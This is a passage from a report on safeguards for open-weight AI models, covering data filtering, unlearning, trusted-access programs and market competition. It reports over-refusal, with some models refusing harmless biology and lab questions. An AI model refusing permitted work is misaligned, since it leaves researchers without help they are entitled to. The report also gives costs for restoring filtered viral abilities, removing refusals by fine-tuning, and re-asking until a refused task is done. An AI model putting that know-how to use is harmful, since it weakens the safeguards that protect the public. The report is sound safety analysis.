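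The first test measured how well each copy predicted the DNA of 12 human viruses that none of them had seen. It used perplexity, which is about 4 for a model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA. The original model scored 3.83, barely better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 3.55 and the control 3.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes used for training, the score fell to 2.16, which means that much of what the model learned was specific to those genomes.

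The researchers then had each version of the model predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None had trained on that virus. The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation, so guessing would score 0.5. The original and the control did no better than guessing, while the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

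Such predictions could help a vaccine designer choose a target that the virus can't easily change, or help an attacker choose which changes to make to the virus. Both would train on the same genomes, just as the marketing firm and the fraudster would train on the same emails, so no protection inside the model could block the attacker without also blocking the vaccine designer. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the information about viruses in these models may also slow vaccine design, a delay that would matter most in a pandemic.

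They also point out that failure matters less in misuse than in legitimate work, since an ineffective weapon does less harm than an ineffective vaccine. A partly restored model might therefore be more useful to an attacker than to a laboratory. But a score of 0.59 on this task gives neither much reason to use Evo 2 instead of the specialized tool.

#### BioRiskEval

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a broader set of tests, BioRiskEval, and applied it to the same version of Evo 2. To test how far training on some viruses carries over to others, they ran two experiments in which they trained the model on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species. Within 50 training steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in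 pretraining. This took less than an hour on a single H100 processor.

Training carried over much less between genera. When the researchers left one genus out of a family of viruses, 1,000 training steps on the rest of the family reduced the perplexity for the missing genus by only about 20%. In another family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Someone restoring the model's abilities would therefore need data on close relatives of the virus they are interested in. A laboratory facing a new virus with no well-studied relatives would have the same problem.

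BioRiskEval also tests how well a model ranks mutations by their measured effect on a virus. The average correlation with the laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 29 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter viruses out of its training data.

Some of the ability seemed to be present without any fine-tuning. When the researchers fitted a simple linear formula to the original Evo 2's internal states, the formula's predictions reached a correlation of 0.159. They take this as a sign that the model had learned about viruses despite the filtering. But the same procedure worked about two thirds as well on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, so much of the correlation may not come from what Evo 2 learned about biology.

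Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering may fail as the only defense, but stress that the restored abilities remain modest and do not amount to a real-world threat. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) similarly says that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so an attacker may need less technical skill than before.

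### What filtering takes away and what it costs to restore

Neither experiment shows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had kept the viruses in its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues addressed this by training filtered and unfiltered models from scratch. They used the design of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

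The researchers compared four filters. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. They tested how well each model predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Filtering out viral proteins had almost no effect on useful work with other proteins. The loss on hidden amino acids changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and filtering even made the largest model slightly better at predicting how non-viral proteins fold. For mutations in non-viral proteins, the rank correlation rose by about 0.23 from the smallest model to the largest, with or without the viral data. For mutations in viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071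 in the filtered ones.

Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest model, the average correlation for mutations fell by 0.342 on retroviruses but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the model worse. The unfiltered model also performed best on retroviruses, so its performance there had further to fall. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* (2026) found that such models generally do worse on viral proteins even without filtering.

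Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost abilities. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids took the most compute, at 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 for $47 to $79. Restoring mutation predictions took 5 to 7 exaFLOPs. The compute needed rose steeply with model size, from under 0.04 exaFLOPs in the two smallest models, so filtering might become a greater obstacle in much larger ones. These figures exclude the work of collecting data, but most of the relevant sequences are already public.

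The researchers also trained the largest models on laboratory measurements of mutations, which is close to what a vaccine laboratory might do. After both models trained on viral and non-viral measurements together, the filtered model's correlation on new viral tests was 0.063 below the unfiltered model's. A filtered model that had first trained on the missing proteins finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered model and performed about as well at every step. This is one of the few direct tests of trainability, and it suggests that a laboratory or an attacker can recover the performance lost to filtering for less than $80.

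Training only on non-viral measurements also raised the filtered model's correlation on viral tests, from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead by 0.091. Ordinary work on other proteins can therefore unintentionally restore some of the ability that filtering removed.

The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and its tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The computing cost was close to that of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which Maiwald and colleagues put at about $50 per run. The cases differ more in the data, because an attacker on a filtered language model has to assemble suitable texts, whereas protein sequences are already in the form that a protein model trains on.

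### Why unlearning damages neighboring science

A developer can aim unlearning at particular knowledge in a finished model, but in fields where harmless and hazardous knowledge mix, it tends to damage the harmless knowledge nearby. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives several reasons. A question about repairing a security flaw uses almost the same words as one about exploiting it. The model's early layers process both questions in much the same way, and the processing differs mainly in later layers. A network also stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated ideas share the same weights.

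A simple case shows the effect. Let f be the internal state for a hazardous question and b the state for a harmless one, each of length 1, and let c be their cosine similarity. A weight matrix W turns these states into Wf and Wb. If the developer deletes the response to f completely, the response to b becomes

Wb − cWf

When c is 0.8, the harmless response shifts by 80% as much as the hazardous one.

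Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning tries to prevent this. Ronchetti runs about 2,000 harmless questions from the same field through the model and finds the main directions, V, of its internal states. The method then removes those directions from whatever reaches the unlearning update ΔW:

output = Wh + ΔW(I − VVᵀ)h

where h is the internal state and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. If h lies entirely along the harmless directions, the second term is zero and the model responds exactly as before.

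This protection limits what the method can remove. In the simple case, with b as the only protected direction, the same deletion now removes only

1 − c²

of the response to f. That is 36% when c is 0.8 and about 10% when c is 0.95. The more closely a hazardous question resembles harmless science, the less the developer can remove without touching the science.

Ronchetti found that 8% of the dimensions in the edited layers captured 95% of the harmless activity, leaving the other 92% free for unlearning. But the free space helps only if enough of the hazardous activity lies in it, and the results suggest that often too little does. The table shows four small models before and after applying the version of the method that trains a low-rank adapter on text about cyberattacks.

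| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

In Qwen, the method made the model refuse far more hazardous requests but barely reduced its hazardous knowledge. In Granite, it removed most of the measurable hazardous knowledge, but also a great deal else. It did nothing for SmolLM3, which almost never refused beforehand. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusals they already tend to give, and does not erase the underlying facts. Someone with the weights could therefore try to remove those refusals.

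All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the matched harmless requests, but this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right, which a security analyst would also need to know.

The method also appeared to resist relearning. Qwen's score did not recover over 100 steps of training on hazardous text, while a model unlearned without the constraint regained half its lost score within 30 steps. However, unlearning had lowered Qwen's score by only 1.2 percentage points, about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was little to recover.

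### How much of biology needs restriction

If the dangerous part of a field is small enough, developers could block it entirely and leave the rest alone. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, argue that this is true of biology. They and other specialists wrote 542 questions and sorted them by risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions on the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting around safety screening. The researchers would remove this material from training data and have models refuse it for almost everyone.
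- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 questions on methods that legitimate scientists use but others could misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. Verified researchers should get answers to these.
- Related Biology has 144 questions that models should always answer, including some about risky subjects at a harmless level of detail.

Marshall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. They illustrate this expert judgment with a conceptual diagram but did not measure the fraction. The claim is plausible for biology as a whole, since most of its tens of millions of published articles have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. But some fields need the restricted knowledge more than others. A plant geneticist might never need it, while the dual-use questions cover methods a virologist may use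 every week.

Existing filters are also much less precise than the experts' categories. The text search in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, caught many harmless documents.

The researchers put the questions to 52 language models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest risky questions (5.6%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most (96.4%). Most models answered at least 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals clustered around subjects close to the boundary between harmless and risky, which vaccine researchers are most likely to ask about.

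A model can become more cautious without refusing many more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. A developer that controls a model can evidently improve how it separates risky questions from harmless ones, at least when ordinary users ask them directly.

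Some tasks have both legitimate and harmful uses. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, a routine laboratory method that people could also misuse. Three Claude models each refused more than half of these requests. However well a model recognizes the task, whether it should answer still depends on who is asking and what they want to build.

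### Separating people instead of knowledge

A provider that keeps control of a model's weights can give hazardous knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from a stranger. Amazon, for example, lets approved security teams loosen Nova's refusals. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built larger access programs for biology.

OpenAI's main offering is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI opened it to qualified business customers in the United States in April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems.

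OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides access into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers more advanced biology and includes a newer model based on GPT-6, but an organization approved for Discovery has to pass another review to get it.

Organizations that don't need the specialized models can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which lists vaccine development as an approved use. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their research. OpenAI also asks for channels to report misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion.

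OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense program* invites developers working on defensive projects such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI sponsors access for the outside developers it has vetted.

Anthropic has been more restrictive with its strongest models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from researchers. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists could use only the less capable Opus models for now. The vendor IntuitionLabs reports that an August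 update cut biology requests passed to an older model by about 85%.

Anthropic is also working with the US government on a program that gives life sciences professionals access to its Mythos models. The program had enrolled its first participants by August.

| Program | Who qualifies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved organizations | Internal use, older model, stricter monitoring |
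| GPT-Rosalind Research | Approved organizations that pass a further review | Internal use; newest model only for a limited set |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | No access for the laboratory's own software |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | General models, only for the uses approved |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of defensive tools | Sponsored projects only |
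| Anthropic's Mythos program | Life sciences professionals, starting with a few participants | Run in partnership with the US government |

#### Who is left out

These programs mostly serve established institutions. A university laboratory outside the United States can't use OpenAI's academic plan, so its institution would need a business agreement. An independent researcher, or a small laboratory with no one to monitor insiders, may not meet the conditions. A company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for its own customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but the program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

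Approved users can also lose access because of decisions they don't control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. When the government lifted the order weeks later, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organizations, so a hospital's security team in another country could not have used it even for legitimate work.

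Verification can also give access to the wrong people. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, that impostors may pass the checks, and that institutions differ in how well they supervise research. It is also easier for a provider to confirm that someone works at a university than to confirm what they intend to do.

#### Access without customization

The access programs also meet only some of a laboratory's needs. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Rosalind explains how to connect the model to a laboratory's files, databases and software, but it does not offer fine-tuning. Those connections may be enough for planning experiments or reviewing literature, but they would not replace the training that turned Gemma into a model of human cells, or let a virologist train a model on a large archive of sequences.

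Virologists who need that kind of training still rely on open biological models. According to *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (2026), technical and biosafety challenges have constrained the use of models such as ESM and Evo in virology. The paper presents LucaVirus, a model built for viruses.

With open models like these, verified access could apply to the data instead. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling the data needed for dangerous tasks, and they find it encouraging that their models became good at predicting a viral family only after training on sequences from it. The weak transfer between genera in Wei and colleagues' experiments also supports this approach. Anyone could download a filtered model, but only approved laboratories could get the sensitive data to complete it. Those laboratories would keep the weights and could train them however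 they liked. This could work for data that scientists have yet to collect or publish, but it is too late for the viral sequences used in these experiments, which anyone can already download.

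## Whether protected open models can compete with unprotected ones

A laboratory that finds a protected open model too limited can download a different one, and so can an attacker. A developer who adds protection must therefore consider whether users will stay, and whether the protection prevents any harm if attackers can use another model.

### The user's choice

Suppose a company is choosing between a protected and an unprotected model, and puts every consideration in dollars per year. It should take the protected model if

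Q + P + L > A + F

where Q is the value of any lead in quality the model has apart from its protection, P is any saving in price, and L is the value of lower legal and safety risk. On the other side, A is the cost of the ability that protection removes, and F is the added cost of fine-tuning.

For example, a software company wants to fine-tune a model to answer patients' questions. Both models are free and equally good apart from the protection, so Q and P are zero. The protected model's answers are slightly worse, which costs $5,000 in staff corrections, and fine-tuning it costs $15,000 more. The company estimates a 2% chance per year that the unprotected model, once fine-tuned, will give a harmful answer that leads to a $1 million claim. For the protected model the chance is 0.5%, so

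L = (0.02 − 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $15,000

The protection costs $20,000 and is worth $15,000, so the company chooses the unprotected model. It would choose the protected model if a claim cost more than about $1.33 million or if the added cost of fine-tuning fell below $10,000.

A company that used the protected model without fine-tuning it would avoid the drawbacks protection has for fine-tuning but would gain little safety, because an unprotected model used the same way would also keep its refusals. Built-in protection is therefore most useful to customers who fine-tune, who also face most of its drawbacks.

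Protection methods vary widely in how much they reduce a model's ability, from a large loss with TAR to very little with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The disadvantage of harder fine-tuning is mostly unknown.

### The unprotected competition

A protected model can't easily compete on price, because the unprotected ones are also free to download. It would need a legal advantage or higher quality, which is hard to achieve. Chinese developers have released the most capable open models since late 2024, according to two public rankings that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed into early 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes these models' popularity mainly to their quality.

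Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular family of open models. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times in 2026 by the time of an August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports 3 billion downloads for Qwen, but that figure comes from Alibaba and includes other platforms.

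Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems download small models repeatedly. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese report on the same Hugging Face data, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known. But figures for actual use also favor Chinese models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, covers one week in October on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. That week, Chinese models processed about half of all tokens and American models 11%, though these totals include closed models.

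People who adapt models have made the same choice. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face hosted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, and users were adding about 180 to 210 a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Some of these are only compressed copies, but Lambert and Brand left out many such copies and still found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen, compared with 11% from Meta's models. Most American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones, according to Wallstreetcn. A developer whose protection makes a model harder to adapt would give up something many of these users want.

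#### How soon an equal appears

If a protected model only matches the best existing open models, an equally capable unprotected model is already available when it is released. If it matched the best closed models, it would take a few months for unprotected open models to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

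The gap may be slightly longer for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models. On short tasks, the stronger one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

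AISI found that the safeguards on these open models largely did not interfere with its tests, and that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

A supervised service faces the same competition at a higher price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The difference was smaller between two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and GLM-5.2 at $6.12. A customer would have to value the closed model's quality or the provider's supervision enough to pay the difference.

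### Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022, is an early example of how users react to a filtered open model. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had removed sexual images from the training data. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported that users could also no longer get good imitations of particular artists, and that some complained the company had "nerfed" the model.

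Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied that the company had filtered out artists, and attributed the loss of their styles to a change in how the model encoded and retrieved data. But the company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and some users expected this to affect other pictures. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, argued that a model "can't create something it has never seen before".

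According to The Decoder, Mostaque defended the filter on safety grounds, saying no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and images of children. He also pointed out that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. This may have reassured the critics, but he was also conceding that the filter would not stop anyone willing to do the training. A couple of weeks later, Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, saying the first one had removed too many pictures of people.

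The case fits the comparison above because users could immediately return to the previous version, which was free and unfiltered, and because the filter had affected the realistic pictures of people that many of them wanted. However, the complaints came from vocal users and can't be used to estimate how many went back to the old version. Users blamed filtering again in 2024 when Stable Diffusion 3 rendered human bodies badly, but 404 Media could not confirm that this was the cause.

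### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after training it to refuse harmful requests. It had also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove some harmful material, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data, which cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own staff then attacked the model.

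They imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train such a model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

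The biology training combined web browsing with specialist data. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. The biology-trained model was also much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and without hints neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

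OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

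The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same harmful training. They may also have underestimated the worst case. For example, they did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, and they describe their training data as fairly small.

The filtering seems to have reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without the reduction in biology data, yet it and the filtered model performed similarly on biology tests once the researchers removed both models' refusals. The same result suggests that halving the data gave little protection. Wallace and colleagues interpret it more hopefully, suggesting that an attacker might not gain much by adding biology data back.

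#### How users received it

Many people adopted gpt-oss even though stronger open models were available. The table combines Epoch AI's capability scores with Lambert and Brand's download counts.

| Model | Released | Capability score | Downloads by May 23, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 8.8 million |
| Qwen3-235B, July reasoning version | July 2025 | 145.8 | about 3.5 million at most |
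| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 11.7 million |

The uncertainty ranges for the first three scores overlap, so gpt-oss-120b may have been about as capable as its rivals from 2025. Its smaller size probably helped it compete, since it has about half as many weights as the Qwen model and less than a fifth as many as DeepSeek-R1, which makes it cheaper to run. Six months after release, it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model in its size class had at the same age. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads, the most in its class.

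An American developer can therefore filter some hazardous data, train a model to refuse, and still attract users. But gpt-oss was no harder to fine-tune than an ordinary model, so its success doesn't show that users would accept a protection that makes fine-tuning harder.

#### Other releases

No major open-weight release appears to have used tamper-resistant training such as TAR, SEAM or BECON. Data filtering has been used more in practice, and developers of biological models have sometimes cited it as a reason open release is acceptable, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

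Thinking Machines Lab released an open model called Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing and a policy of releasing models in stages so that defenders have time to prepare. It treats separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a subject for research, which suggests that the company doesn't think any existing method is ready.

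### Whether protection matters if attackers can go elsewhere

Some argue that protecting a model is pointless while an equally capable unprotected one exists. Attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse, so the protection inconveniences legitimate users without preventing any attacks. OpenAI used a version of this reasoning for gpt-oss. Because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights, OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do.

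The argument covers only deliberate misuse, and not the accidental loss of refusals.

Marginal risk can also be misleading over many releases. If each new open model scored two points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge, every release would look almost harmless, but ten of them would raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and that developers will then probably need new methods, such as ones that stop users from training a model toward certain tasks.

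The opposing argument is that protection matters most for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, because attackers have no unprotected alternative at that point. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an unprotected open model will match it in July. If another developer releases an open model with the same ability in March, without protection, attackers get the ability four months earlier. A protection that lasted those four months would let defenders keep that time to prepare and still give everyone else access to the model, but one that an attacker could remove in a day would save defenders almost none of it.

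Few existing protections meet this standard. Independent testers have used just hundreds of fine-tuning steps to break defenses added after pretraining. Filtering lasts longer on some kinds of training data, but for gpt-oss it made no clear difference to biology scores. It also does nothing against an ability that depends on general skill. Cybersecurity may be such an ability, because Wallace and colleagues traced most of their model's failures there to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and poor tool use.

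It may also be too late to protect the first open model capable of some kinds of attack. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Protecting a later model would not take this ability away from anyone who has GLM-5.3. The argument for protecting the first capable model remains stronger in biology, if no open model can yet give a novice serious help with a weapon.

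It applies mainly to the developers of the leading open models, which come mostly from China. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. If China restricted future releases, unprotected models that match protected ones would take longer to appear, although everyone would keep the models they had already downloaded.

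### Laws and commercial incentives

Governments could make protected models more attractive by requiring protection or by making unprotected releases expensive. If only one country required protection, its users might just switch to foreign models. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg made a related complaint when Meta returned to open releases in August 2026, criticizing American restrictions for benefiting foreign laboratories.

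Current rules on open models depend largely on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of those models must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, so all three fall below the threshold, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires developers above that threshold to publish safety information, but it doesn't require models to resist tampering.

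These rules don't apply to most people who modify models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the Basque project's 3.5 billion were roughly 0.02% of that. Harmful fine-tuning usually takes far less. Ordinary customers therefore avoid a heavy legal burden, but they also have no legal reason to prefer a model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning.

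Liability could give companies a reason to choose a protected model. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and can make a company liable for a product it has substantially modified. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. The software company in the example might then be liable for harm its fine-tuned model caused, even if the original developer was not. If that raised the expected claim from $1 million to $1.5 million, L would rise to $22,500 and the protected model would become the better choice.

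Export controls can affect whether a developer publishes a model, but they can't recall copies already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can still reduce risk if governments apply them at the right points.

Insurers and large buyers could lead companies to choose protected models without any new law. In the example, a $6,000 discount on the company's insurance would be enough. A hospital network could have the same effect by buying only from suppliers that use protected models. Insurers and buyers would both need a reliable way to tell which protections work. An insurer that relied on developers' own tests might have given a discount for TAR based on early claims that its developers later scaled back.
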